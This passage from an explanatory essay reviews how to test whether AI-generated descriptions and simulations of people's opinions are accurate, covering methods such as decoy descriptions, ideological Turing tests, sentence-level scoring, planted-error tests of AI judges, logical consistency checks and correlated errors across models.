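One explanation is that the AI stated the same opinions more clearly. Someone with firm views who finds writing difficult may write a hesitant paragraph, and a text that makes her seem more confident would then be more accurate. Röttger and colleagues tested this by comparing readers' impressions with what the writers reported about themselves, and found that the AI's help made the impressions less accurate. This is strong evidence against the explanation in general, although the AI may still have described some writers better than they described themselves.

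The writers may also have changed their minds. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which writing with AI changed both the opinions people expressed and those they held afterwards. If a writer's agreement with a proposal rises from 65 to 70 as she reads the AI's paragraph, she can correctly endorse a text that overstates her original opinion. The writers rated their agreement before they saw the AI's paragraph, so detecting such changes would require a second rating afterwards.

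In a limited sense, "false endorsement" still seems the best explanation for many of the cases. A writer knows what she means and can read that meaning into the AI's words, but she has no special knowledge of how strangers will read them. She may be right that the paragraph is compatible with her view but wrong about the impression it will give.

In a further study with 669 writers, some saw a notice that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, but the notice had no reliable effect on how often they edited or preferred the AI's paragraph. Röttger and colleagues infer that ignorance of this tendency is unlikely to explain the writers' choices. However, a writer can't learn from a general warning whether the paragraph in front of her exaggerates her view.

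Writers may also accept some exaggeration in return for better prose. The researchers generated several drafts and picked the one that a trained model predicted would distort the writer's stance least. With this method, the AI's paragraphs made writers seem 3.4 points more extreme, down from 7.4, but writers preferred the AI's paragraph in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. A company that chose between the two systems by writers' preferences alone would pick the one that distorts their views more.

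### Descriptions that fit anyone

A system can get people to endorse its descriptions of them by being vague or flattering. Maria would probably accept the description "Maria wants homes that ordinary people can afford, but she worries about policies that backfire," and so would most people in her city if it were written about them. This tendency to accept vague descriptions as personal and accurate is called the Barnum effect. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) traces the evidence to a 1949 study by the psychologist Bertram Forer, whose participants rated generic personality statements as highly accurate because they believed the statements were specifically about them. Later research found that people rate favourable descriptions as more accurate and their source as more skilled.

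The same thing seems to happen with chatbots. *Divination by Prompt* (2026) examined posts on the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu about using language models to tell fortunes. Many users who expressed a clear opinion called the DeepSeek model highly accurate, sometimes "scarily" so. The paper attributes this largely to the Barnum effect and to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence that fits what you already believe, and adds that people are more likely to post about an astonishing success than a failure. Customers' praise for their digital twins could be misleading for the same reasons.

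### Defending a choice one did not make

People can also endorse specific descriptions that are false. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

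Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including swaps they later said they had noticed, the figure was at most 26%. Many explained a choice they hadn't made, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had. Independent raters found these explanations as detailed, emotional and confident as those for real choices. The researchers called the effect choice blindness.

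Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, found the same effect with moral opinions, though people may care more about politics than about strangers' faces. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9. A hidden slip of paper then reversed the meaning of two statements without changing the ratings. For example, someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now appeared to agree that it should be permitted. Participants read out their answers and explained them.

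Participants corrected or later reported noticing 47% of the reversals. Most (69%) accepted at least one, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of an opinion they had just given. They were more likely to notice a reversal if they had expressed a strong opinion, but they missed 31% of reversals even when their answer was at one end of the scale.

Someone who reads "your answers show that you support the rent cap" is in a similar position. She may trust that the system read her answers correctly and look for reasons why she would have given them. Accepting the description doesn't show that she has no opinion, since people often accept a record about themselves without checking it.

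A person's confidence in a description may help show whether it is right. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered participants' answers to a Swedish election survey, and participants detected no more than 22% of the altered answers. In a similar experiment in Argentina, *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) found that participants were less confident about altered answers than about real ones, even when they hadn't noticed the change. Unlike the Swedish participants, they did not change how they intended to vote.

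### Moving towards the description

A description can also change or strengthen the opinion it describes. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback about voters' own survey answers made them see themselves as more open to competing candidates, at least briefly. Most of the people interviewed for *Understanding Fortunetelling with Large Language Models in China* (2026) came away more confident in what they already believed.

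*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* measured how far people move towards an AI's answer. Participants judged whether 12 faces looked more happy or more sad overall, saw an AI's judgement, and could then change their own. They changed it in 32.72% of trials when the AI disagreed with them and 0.3% when it agreed. People may defer less to an AI about their own opinions than about faces. The researchers could count these changes only because participants had answered before seeing the AI's judgement.

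### Answering first and rating decoys

*Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* used the same order with 88 crowd workers and their digital twins. When a twin was confident enough to answer a survey question automatically, the worker also answered it before seeing the twin's prediction. Across all test questions, including those that the twins left to the workers, the predictions were off by an average of 1.22 points on the seven-point scale.

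At the end, 60.7% of workers said that their twin's recommendations "often" aligned with their choices, and 31.5% said "sometimes". The workers never saw the system's predictions for anyone else, so we cannot tell whether they would have said the same about a stranger's twin.

Decoys would provide this comparison. A decoy is a description that the system wrote for someone else, preferably someone of the same age, income and party. Maria would first state her view in her own words. She would then read several descriptions in random order, without knowing which was hers, and say whether each one as a whole stated her view. The researcher could then calculate

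$$\text{specific information} = P(\text{accept own}) - P(\text{accept decoy})$$

Suppose 100 people each judge a description of their own views and a decoy written about a stranger. If 80 accept their own and 70 accept the decoy, acceptance is 10 percentage points higher when the description is about the right person. A company could truthfully advertise 80% endorsement, even though 70% of people also endorsed a description of somebody else.

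The result looks even weaker when expressed as a choice between the two texts. If people pick the one they accept, and toss a coin when they accept both or neither, they will pick their own 55% of the time (50% plus half of the 10-point difference). In practice, someone who accepts both may still think one fits better, so asking people to choose can reveal differences that a yes-or-no question would not.

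The choice of decoys determines what the difference measures. Suppose only 40% of people would accept a description of someone picked at random from the whole city. The gap between that figure and 80% then has two parts:

$$80 - 40 = (80 - 70) + (70 - 40) = 10 + 30$$

Thirty of the 40 points come from knowing what kind of person Maria is, and only 10 from knowing anything more about her. A company that used random decoys could present all 40 as evidence that its system understands individuals.

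Even the 10 points could be due to chance. If people's verdicts on the two descriptions are independent, the margin of error is about 12 points either way with 100 participants and about 6 with 400.

The difference can be small even when the descriptions are right, because similar people often agree. If two renters in their thirties hold the same view of the rent cap, an accurate description of one is also accurate for the other. The 10-point difference is evidence about whether the descriptions distinguish people from others like them. To judge whether the descriptions are right, we can use the 80%, though vagueness and flattery can inflate it.

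Decoys should be as long and as well written as the real descriptions, because Röttger's writers often preferred clearer prose that misrepresented them. A version of Maria's own description with the position reversed would also help. If she accepts both "supports the cap" and "opposes the cap", her acceptance of either is poor evidence of a settled view.

Finally, the researcher should repeat the original question about the rent cap. If Maria ticked 2 before reading the descriptions and ticks 4 afterwards, she may sincerely endorse "Maria supports the rent cap", but that doesn't show that the system was right about her view when it wrote the sentence.

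## Judging by resemblance: imitation tests and outside judges

Maria may be unavailable to judge a description of her view, or she may accept a wrong one because it is well written. A researcher can instead ask someone else whether she could have written the text. The method comes from the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

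### The ideological Turing test

In a 2011 Econlib post, the economist Bryan Caplan adapted the imitation test to measure how well people understand their political opponents. Paul Krugman, a liberal economist, had said that liberals can explain what conservatives think but conservatives can't do the reverse. Caplan, a libertarian, offered to join a chat room with five liberal social scientists. Liberal readers would question all six for an hour, then vote on who wasn't really a liberal. Krugman would do the same among libertarians. To pass, a person has to be as clear and persuasive in stating a view they reject as the people who hold it.

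The law professor Ilya Somin, also a libertarian, soon tried writing as a liberal. In *Assessing My Ideological Turing Test* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2011), he reports that more readers thought he had failed than succeeded. But they knew he was a libertarian, so they may have been looking for mistakes.

Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test*, hid this information from the judges. They recruited 600 people, 100 on each side of three British controversies: Brexit, Covid-19 vaccines and veganism. Each person wrote three reasons someone on their own side might give and three an opponent might give. The researchers rewrote the reasons in the first person and removed sarcastic remarks. Another 1,200 people each rated their agreement with 60 of these arguments on a seven-point scale, without knowing which side the writers were on.

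Brand and colleagues used two tests. An argument passed the absolute test if a genuine holder of the position chose "agree" or "strongly agree". It passed the relative test if its rating was at least as high as the average rating, rounded to the nearest point, that genuine holders gave to their own side's arguments.

| Writers | Position they imitated | Passed absolute test | Passed relative test |
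|---|---|---|---|
| Vegans | Against veganism | 32% | 71% |
| Non-vegans | For veganism | 71% | 71% |
| Vaccine opponents | For vaccines | 54% | 54% |
| Vaccine supporters | Against vaccines | 49% | 54% |
| Brexit supporters | Against Brexit | 46% | 64% |
| Brexit opponents | For Brexit | 44% | 66% |

The vegans' two scores differ so much because non-vegans rated their own side's arguments only 4.49 on average, which rounds to 4, or "neither agree nor disagree". A vegan could therefore pass the relative test with an argument that left non-vegans indifferent.

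People who passed thought somewhat better of their opponents. On veganism, 70% of those who passed the absolute test rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral, compared with 44% of those who failed. For the relative test, the figures were 58% and 56%. Much of the gap on the absolute test may be a difference between vegans and non-vegans, since non-vegans passed that test far more often. Contrary to the researchers' predictions, people who spent more time reading about an issue or discussing it with opponents were no more likely to pass.

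This version of the test measures knowledge of a group, because any reason that most supporters of a rent cap accept would pass, whether or not it is Maria's.

### What the judges miss

Experimental History's *Both Democrats and Republicans can pass the Ideological Turing Test* describes a study closer to Caplan's proposal. The researchers randomly assigned a party to each of 902 American Democrats and Republicans and had them write at least 100 words on why they belonged to it, so about half had to pretend. Another 746 people judged 16 statements each as real or fake and earned a bonus for correct answers. The judges did no better than chance, even on statements supposedly from their own party, and their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

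The fakes were not perfect, though. A statistical classifier identified about 70% of the statements correctly, so there was a difference that human readers missed. *Identity from the Outside* proposes a score for judges who choose between two options:

$$\text{advantage} = |2p - 1|$$

Here $p$ is the share of correct choices. The readers' advantage was about 0 and the classifier's was 0.4. Whether "nobody could tell the difference" therefore depends on the judges as well as the text, so a company that makes this claim should say which judges it used.

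The study also shows why an imitation test can't establish that a description is true. When a Democrat's "I'm a Republican because" statement passed as sincere, it was still wrong about the writer's party.

### Imitating a named person

One of the first experiments with a named person used Daniel Dennett, the philosopher who compared beliefs to patterns in noisy data. For *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023), Schwitzgebel and colleagues trained GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on Dennett's writings. They then showed 425 people five answers to each of ten questions, four of them written by the model, and asked them to pick Dennett's.

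The 25 experts on Dennett's work chose correctly 51% of the time. Guessing would have given 20%, and the researchers had expected 80%. If an expert either recognised Dennett's answer or guessed among all five, the share $r$ that they recognised satisfies

$$r + \frac{1-r}{5} = 0.51$$

which gives $r \approx 0.39$. On two of the ten questions, experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's own. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, and 98 ordinary participants were close to chance. GPT-3 is now many generations old, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. They also don't reveal how often the model stated a view that Dennett rejected. An expert might have chosen a machine-written answer precisely because it put his position well.

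Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-impersonated debate contributions are more authentic, relevant and coherent than their original*, compared what the imitations said with what the people had said. They took 520 answers by 112 panellists on *Question Time*, a BBC programme on which politicians and other public figures answer an audience's questions. They gave GPT-4 Turbo the same questions and the opening paragraph of each speaker's Wikipedia article, and told it to answer as that speaker. In June 2024, a sample of 948 British adults rated the answers, believing that all of them were real.

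Participants rated the imitations as more authentic than the real answers. The difference was large when they saw one answer at a time (an effect size of 0.55, where 0 means no difference and 1 means a complete difference) and smaller when they saw both side by side (0.28). They did not accept every answer as authentic, though, and gave a real answer a lower rating when the researchers attached it to the wrong speaker.

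Participants also found the imitations more coherent and relevant. In 404 Media's *Scientists Asked AI to Impersonate 112 Public Figures*, Herbold says the comparison of coherence was "a bit unfair" because the panellists were speaking off the cuff on television.

Participants who compared the two answers judged about half of the pairs to be different in content and only a third to be similar. The imitations that stayed closer to what the speaker had said did not seem more authentic (the correlation was −0.16). Herbold and colleagues then examined 50 of the 255 pairs that differed:

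| What the researchers found | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Both answers took the same stance | 16 |
| The answers took different stances | 13 |
| Only the model answered the question | 14 |
| Only the speaker answered the question | 2 |
| Both answered, but the question required no stance | 5 |

If those 50 pairs are typical, the model took a different stance in about 13% of all its imitations (255/520 × 13/50). The sample is small, so the true figure could plausibly be between 7% and 19%.

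The 14 pairs in which only the model answered are a less obvious problem. The panellist had avoided the question, perhaps deliberately. A newspaper that printed the imitation would credit them with an answer they never gave.

### Right voice, wrong position

A person's voice and position can vary independently. Suppose Maria writes in short, blunt sentences, and the briefing convinced her that the rent cap would slow construction. The target is the view she expressed in her latest answer, when she ticked 2 (oppose).

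| | Right position | Wrong position |
|---|---|---|
| **Right voice** | "Yes, I signed the letter. Then I read the numbers. Fewer flats? No thanks." | "Eleven years of renting here. Eleven rises. Cap it. What are we waiting for?" |
| **Flat voice** | "Maria opposes the rent cap because she expects it to reduce the supply of new housing." | "Maria supports the rent cap because she believes it would make housing more affordable." |

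Someone who knows how Maria writes but not what she thinks of the cap would probably accept both texts in the top row and reject both in the bottom row. A pollster needs the texts on the left, which state her actual view. The blunt text in favour of the cap is the most dangerous of the four, because readers who recognise her voice may assume the view is hers too. The flat text against the cap would fail any imitation test, although it describes her position accurately.

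Judges can also be wrong about voice. The *Question Time* imitations almost never used phrases such as "I think", which the real speakers used often, and they repeated far more of the question's words. Participants still found them authentic. They may have compared each answer with a general idea of how such a politician talks, which the opening of a Wikipedia article can supply.

### Automated measures of resemblance

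Human judges are slow and expensive, so researchers also measure resemblance by computer. In *Point of Order*, Merrill and Srivastava (2025) simulated meetings of an American school board, an appeals court in Washington and a district council in New Zealand. They trained language models on transcripts of real meetings, in some cases with tags that marked the purpose of each remark, such as proposing a motion.

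They used three measures of how closely a simulated speaker resembled the real one. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts things the speaker really said but that the model did not see in training. For a passage of $N$ words (in practice, words and parts of words) it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)$$

where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each word after seeing the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely words. Training on tagged transcripts reduced perplexity from 20.37 to 6.64.

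Whether a model predicts a person's position correctly barely affects its perplexity. Suppose Maria says "oppose" once in a 100-word speech. One model gives that word a probability of 50%, and another, which predicts that she will support the cap, gives it 5%. If they predict the other 99 words equally well, the second model's perplexity is higher by a factor of only $10^{1/100}$, or about 2%.

For the classifier fool rate, the researchers train a separate program for each speaker to distinguish that speaker's remarks from everyone else's. The rate is the share of simulated remarks that this program classifies as the speaker's own. Speaker attribution accuracy is stricter because a program has to choose among all the speakers. The score is the share of simulated remarks it assigns to the intended speaker.

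After training on tagged transcripts, the Qwen model had a fool rate of 61% but an attribution accuracy of only 33%. Many of its remarks could have come from the right councillor but sounded more like a colleague, which is the problem of individuation applied to voice. The main results leave out speakers whom the programs couldn't reliably recognise from their real remarks, so those results describe people with a fairly distinctive way of talking.

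A model can get better at imitating someone's speech without giving a more coherent account of their position. When Merrill and Srivastava trained the LLaMA model on tagged transcripts, its fool rate rose from 38% to 59%, but the share of simulated speakers whose comments agreed with the vote they later cast fell from 93% to 74%. These averages cover only three institutions, and the results vary widely between them, so the fall may be due to chance. None of the measures compares a simulated councillor's vote with the real councillor's.

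The researchers also showed crowd workers a real and a simulated excerpt side by side and asked which conversation was human. The workers were right 45.5% of the time, and Merrill and Srivastava conclude that the simulations were largely indistinguishable from real meetings. But workers identified the real excerpt 60% of the time against GPT's simulations and only 36% against LLaMA's. By the formula above, their advantage was 0.20 for GPT and 0.28 for LLaMA. If the difference is not due to chance, the workers could tell LLaMA's simulations from real meetings better than GPT's, but usually mistook the simulation for the real one. A simulation can also pass this test without resembling any particular councillor, because the workers judged only whether the conversation seemed human.

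### Scoring sentence by sentence

A single score for a whole text can hide sentences that are out of character. Shin, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior*, give the example of a model told to write about its day as someone "neither extrovert nor introvert". One version describes an ordinary day with a little company, while another swings between loving a crowd and longing to be alone. A score for the whole text places both midway between extrovert and introvert, which matches the instruction.

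Shin and colleagues instead had GPT-4o score each sentence from 1 to 5 on the relevant trait. If $s_i$ is the score of sentence $i$ and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores, then

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[s_i = s_{\text{target}}] \qquad\qquad \text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{2\sigma}{5-1}$$

In practice, the target is a range of scores. Their third measure compares the spread of sentence scores when the model writes the same text several times.

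The same method could apply to opinions. Suppose a text is meant to express a neutral view of the rent cap, and its four sentences score 5, 5, 1 and 1 for support. No sentence is neutral, so accuracy is 0, even though the average is the neutral score of 3. Consistency is also 0, because $\sigma$ is 2. A text whose four sentences all score 3 gets 1 on both measures.

GPT-4o was worse at portraying people who are neutral on a trait than people who are high on it. When Shin and colleagues told it to be high on one of five traits, such as "agreeable", an average of 98% of its sentences fitted that level in interviews, 93% in essays and 95% in social media posts. When they told it to be neutral on the same traits, the averages were 40%, 22% and 19%. These are personality traits, but a model with the same weakness on political questions would misdescribe moderates most.

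A low consistency score doesn't always indicate an error. Many people see strong reasons on both sides of an issue, and an accurate text about such a person would contain some sentences that score 5 and others that score 1. So the researcher should score the person's own writing the same way and compare the two scores.

### Testing AI judges with planted errors

Sentence-level scoring works only if the model assigning the scores is a good judge. Shin and colleagues tested this by having six people compare 250 pairs of sentences. GPT-4o's scores mostly agreed with theirs, though a model can agree closely with people and still miss a whole class of errors.

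In *S2-MAS*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had six people score 100 computer-written profiles based on survey records, using a five-point scale for qualities such as accuracy, coverage and consistency. Two AI judges, DeepSeek Flash and GLM Flash, scored the same profiles. Each came within one point of the human average 94% of the time, so on this evidence they are equally good.

The researchers then planted errors by changing facts, adding unsupported claims, inserting contradictions or removing information the profile should have contained. They checked whether each judge lowered the relevant score. When information was removed, GLM lowered its score in all 24 usable cases and DeepSeek in only 2. DeepSeek did best on contradictions, lowering the relevant score 76% of the time.

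The high agreement with people was misleading because the task was easy, as with the modal-answer baseline. The original profiles had very few omissions to find, and the human raters gave full marks for coverage in 591 of 600 ratings. A judge that always awarded 5 would have agreed with them almost perfectly without reading the profiles.

The choice of judge affects how many incomplete descriptions pass. Suppose 30 of 100 descriptions of voters leave out an important qualification, such as Maria supporting a cap only on large landlords. A judge that catches 8% of omissions and raises no false alarms will flag two or three descriptions and pass about 97. Of those it passes, about 28% will still be incomplete, compared with 30% before anyone checked and none if the judge had caught every omission.

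Omissions seem to be a general weakness of AI judges. A judge can check a claim in a description by looking for support in the source, but to find an omission it has to work out what the description should have contained. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), researchers asked language models to correct lists of acceptable answers to a vocabulary task. The two smaller models removed 71% and 86% of the wrong answers the researchers had added, but restored only 10% and 15% of the right answers the researchers had deleted. A larger model restored 38%, but it also proposed more than five unnecessary additions for each list that had nothing missing.

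A judge that objects to everything will catch every planted error, so researchers also have to test it on descriptions without errors. Even then, the results may not apply to naturally occurring mistakes. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written medical notes, found that detection and false alarms both rose steeply when researchers switched from planted omissions to notes from real products. Planted errors are more useful for identifying a bad judge than for measuring exactly how good a judge is.

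Human judges need the same test. *PersEvalBench* (2026) covers cases in which an AI system underuses or overuses what it knows about a user. Human judges caught 94.4% of the underuse cases but only 56.3% of the overuse cases. The best AI judge caught 63.9% of the underuse cases.

### Judges who know the person

Strangers and language models may be the wrong judges. Maria's sister, who has heard her argue about housing for years, might spot a false description at once. *Identity from the Outside* treats a stranger, a colleague and a spouse as different instruments, because someone close to a person knows how that person has changed as well as what they are like now.

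The evidence so far only partly supports this. Some knowledge of philosophy clearly helped people recognise Dennett's answers, but experts on his work did no better than blog readers. In the *Question Time* study, participants familiar with a speaker gave almost the same spread of authenticity ratings as everyone else, though there were too few of them to rule out a small difference. Neither study used judges chosen for knowing the person privately, so a sister or spouse might do much better.

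How much it helps to know the person probably depends on the target. Maria's sister should be an excellent judge of her voice and a good judge of how she usually reacts to proposals like the rent cap. She has no special knowledge of Maria's questionnaire answers and may not know about the briefing. If they last discussed the cap on the day Maria signed the letter, her sister will accept the blunt text in favour of the cap and reject the flat but correct text against it. She may also assume that Maria agrees with her.

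A researcher can find out by testing the sister too. The sister would first say where she thinks Maria stands, then judge all four texts from the table and a version of Maria's own words with a qualification removed. If she accepts both blunt texts, she is a good judge of how Maria talks, but the researcher will need other evidence of what Maria thinks.

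## Checks that need no answer from the person

Sometimes nobody can ask Maria a new question, and nobody who knows her is available to judge. A company may still have the system's output, old survey data from other people, and perhaps something she wrote. It can easily check a description against these. Such checks can prove that something is wrong, but passing them usually proves very little.

### Logical consistency

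Suppose a system reports that men rate a claim's harmfulness at 2 out of 6 on average, that women rate it at 4, and that people in general rate it at 5. At least one figure must be wrong, because the average for a population of men and women has to lie between the averages for the two groups. Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2026), in *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?*, built two tests on this example. If $\mu$ is the average rating that the model simulates, the share of men implied by its "average" person is

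$$q = \frac{\mu_{\text{average}} - \mu_{\text{women}}}{\mu_{\text{men}} - \mu_{\text{women}}}$$

Here $q$ is (5 − 4)/(2 − 4), or −0.5, which is impossible because the share of men in a population can't be negative. A model passes the weak test if $q$ falls between 0 and 1 on a large enough share of the claims about a topic. It passes the strong test if a single $q$ fits all of those claims. Suppose the average person's rating is 3 instead of 5, which makes $q$ 0.5. On another claim, men give 1, women give 5 and the average person gives 4.6, which makes $q$ 0.1. Each value is possible on its own, but the model fails the strong test because the share of men among "people in general" can't change from one claim to the next.

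Neumann and colleagues applied the tests to content moderation. Fact-checkers receive more claims than they can investigate, and one way to choose among them is by which could harm particular groups. The researchers assembled 160 claims on divisive topics such as abortion, less divisive ones such as sport, and control claims such as "A circle is round." They had language models rate each claim as a man, as a woman and as an average person, and tried four wordings of the "average" instruction.

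On the four most divisive topics, the models mostly failed both tests. Of 96 combinations of model, topic and wording, 12 passed the weak test when it required a possible $q$ on 80% of claims, and 2 passed when it required 90%. Nineteen passed the strong test.

Some of the failures may be noise. If a model gives men and women the same opinion apart from random variation, the average person's rating will fall between theirs only about one time in three, because each of the three ratings is equally likely to be in the middle. Some of the passes also mean little. With one wording, Amazon's Titan model passed the strong test on claims about Black Americans for every share of men from 0 to 100%, so its ratings were too imprecise to rule out any share.

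Another check from the same paper compares the simulated gap between men and women with the gap that people who know the subject expect. They expect no gap on control claims, such as that a circle is round, and some gap on abortion. None of the nine models met both expectations. One version of GPT-3.5 put men and women 3.4 points apart on abortion and 0.45 points apart on the control claims, while GPT-4 showed almost no gap on either. This check can prove an error only if the expectation is correct, and a model can pass it by repeating a stereotype.

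In an earlier version of their paper, Neumann and colleagues (2025) also compared successive releases of the same model. Simulated men's ratings of claims about Black Americans moved by about two points on the six-point scale between the June and November 2023 releases of GPT-3.5. Real men's opinions are very unlikely to have moved that far in five months, so at least one release was wrong about them.

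A model can also become more accurate while becoming less consistent. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on real people's ratings of 40 claims, its gender gaps became statistically indistinguishable from real ones on every topic, up from 70% of topics with an ordinary prompt. But its pass rate on the weak test fell from 44% to 19%. A buyer who checked only consistency would have rejected the version whose gender gaps better matched real ones.

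The same kind of logic applies to a description of one person. If a system puts a 70% chance on Maria supporting both the rent cap and a new housing tax, but only a 60% chance on her supporting the cap, it has made a mistake whatever she thinks. Lowering the first figure to 50% removes the contradiction, but both figures may still be badly wrong.

### People are inconsistent too

Maria might agree that the city should cap rents and, a few questions later, that landlords should be free to set them. A digital twin that never contradicts itself would then be wrong about her. Bang and colleagues found that simulated attitudes tend to be too consistent with one another.

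The objection applies to systems that imitate Maria but not to systems that make statements about her. A system's statements about her have to be compatible with each other even if her opinions aren't. For example, a system can consistently report that Maria agreed with two statements that contradict each other. The objection also doesn't apply to Neumann's weak test, because averages obey arithmetic even when the people being averaged have inconsistent opinions.

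A twin that answers in Maria's place should contradict itself as often as she does. If nobody knows how often that is, existing surveys may show how often other people contradict themselves. Suppose 15% of voters agree with both statements about rents. Among the twins of a representative sample of 100 voters, about 15 should also agree with both, and a count of 0 would be as suspicious as 30. Even a count of exactly 15 wouldn't show that those twins belong to the voters who agree with both statements.

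### The structure of a whole set of answers

Employees who say they feel full of energy at work usually also say they are enthusiastic about their job. Those two answers may reveal little about whether they welcome a reorganisation. Psychologists explain such patterns with factors, underlying traits that make the answers to a group of questions rise and fall together. A questionnaire's factor structure describes which questions go with which factor.

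A simulated sample can get every question's average right and still get the relationships between answers wrong. If you shuffled the answers to each question separately among the respondents to a real survey, every average would stay the same but those relationships would disappear.

One common measure of these connections is Cronbach's alpha, which *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions* (2026) uses as a diagnostic rather than as proof of validity. For $r$ questions about the same trait, with answers $Y_j$, it is

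$$\alpha = \frac{r}{r-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j \mathrm{Var}(Y_j)}{\mathrm{Var}\left(\sum_j Y_j\right)}\right)$$

Alpha is high when people who score high on one question also score high on the others. If each simulated person chose the same option for every question, and different people chose different options, alpha would be 1. So a simulation should match the alpha of real answers rather than exceed it.

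Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, ran a broad test of structure using a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees from spring 2020. The survey had 68 questions about attitudes to change, engagement at work and job performance. They gave 37 language models the profiles of 100 of these employees, which included age, role and sector but no survey answers, and had the models fill in the questionnaire for each employee. They scored each simulated sample from 0 to 1 on how well it reproduced the spread of answers, the correlations between questions, the alpha of one scale, the differences between groups, and an indirect link in which better attitudes to change go with more engagement and so with better performance.

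| Source of the 100 sets of answers | Score |
|---|---|
| The 100 employees themselves | 0.89 |
| Statistical model fitted to the other 163 employees | 0.82 |
| Best language model | 0.81 |
| Median language model | 0.71 |
| Average of the language models' answers | 0.56 |

(The employees' own answers score less than 1 because any 100 people differ somewhat from the full 263.)

The statistical model is a Gaussian copula. It learns how often people choose each answer and which answers go together, then generates random respondents with the same patterns. It had an advantage over the language models because it was trained on other employees' answers to the same questions. But it had no information about the 100 employees, so a method can score 0.82 without describing any particular person.

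The language models' answers looked plausible and got the direction of the main relationships right. For example, all 37 models gave managers higher total scores than other staff, as in the real data. But the answers did not reproduce the finer structure. By a standard threshold, 67% of the pairs of traits within a questionnaire were too closely related to count as separate, compared with 33% among real employees. Alpha was higher than in the real data in 79% of comparisons. Simulated employees also used less of the scale. The typical spread across one person's answers was 0.79 points, compared with 1.19 for real employees. A simple classifier could distinguish almost every simulated employee from a real one.

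Similarity in factor structure is easy to overstate. On the engagement questionnaire, the average similarity between simulated and real structure was 0.86, where 1 means identical. It was still 0.76 when the researchers shuffled the labels on the questions, and ten of the 37 models scored no higher than shuffling could produce. The average on the job performance questionnaire was slightly lower, at 0.83, but it was much better evidence of a real match because shuffling reduced it to 0.37.

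The simulations also showed relationships that the real data did not. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė picked seven indirect links that had no detectable effect among the employees, and four of them appeared in the models' pooled answers. Pooling makes small effects easier to detect, so this comparison is slightly unfair to the models, but a typical single model still produced two of the seven.

Failing a structure test is good evidence that a simulated sample is wrong somewhere, provided the real data come from a similar population. It doesn't show whose answers are wrong. Passing is no evidence that any individual's answers are right, as the copula's random respondents show.

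### Agreement between models and between runs

Suppose five language models predict Maria's latest answer on the rent cap, which was 2. All five learned from similar text that renters support rent caps, and they predict 4, 4, 5, 4 and 4. They agree almost perfectly and are all on the wrong side. We can write model $m$'s prediction as

$$\hat{a}_m = a + b + e_m$$

where $a$ is Maria's answer, $b$ is the bias the models share and $e_m$ is model $m$'s own error. Averaging many models shrinks the part that comes from $e_m$ but leaves $b$ as it was. Nobody can detect $b$ by comparing the models with each other, because it cancels out of every comparison.

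When the errors of $k$ models have an average correlation of $\rho$, the models are worth only this many independent ones:

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

The effect is large in tasks with known answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. Nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three leading models had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula, the three models were worth about 1.2 independent models.

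A majority vote can do worse than a single good model when the models make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. Using better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the errors of more accurate models were more alike.

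Repeated runs of one model are even weaker evidence, because they share all of its biases. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, concludes that a model's agreement with itself indicates correctness only under some conditions. In the Lithuanian audit, most models repeated their answers at least as reliably as people normally do on such questionnaires, but still failed the structure tests.

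Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement, because if two models give different answers for one expert on one question, at least one answer doesn't match what the expert said. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) had several models answer a security survey as if they were the same human experts, and the models rarely gave similar answers.

Varying the evidence may help more than varying the model. Gara (2026), in *The Model as One Rater Among Several*, had nine models from eight laboratories place political parties in the Middle East and North Africa on scales from −10 to +10. The models agreed closely, at 0.86 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement. But in a small pilot, giving one model documents to score from changed its placements more than switching models did.

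### What someone wrote and what they think

A system that reads the public letter Maria signed will conclude every time that she supports the cap. That conclusion is a reliable reading of the letter and correctly describes her public position, but it contradicts what she has since told the pollster.

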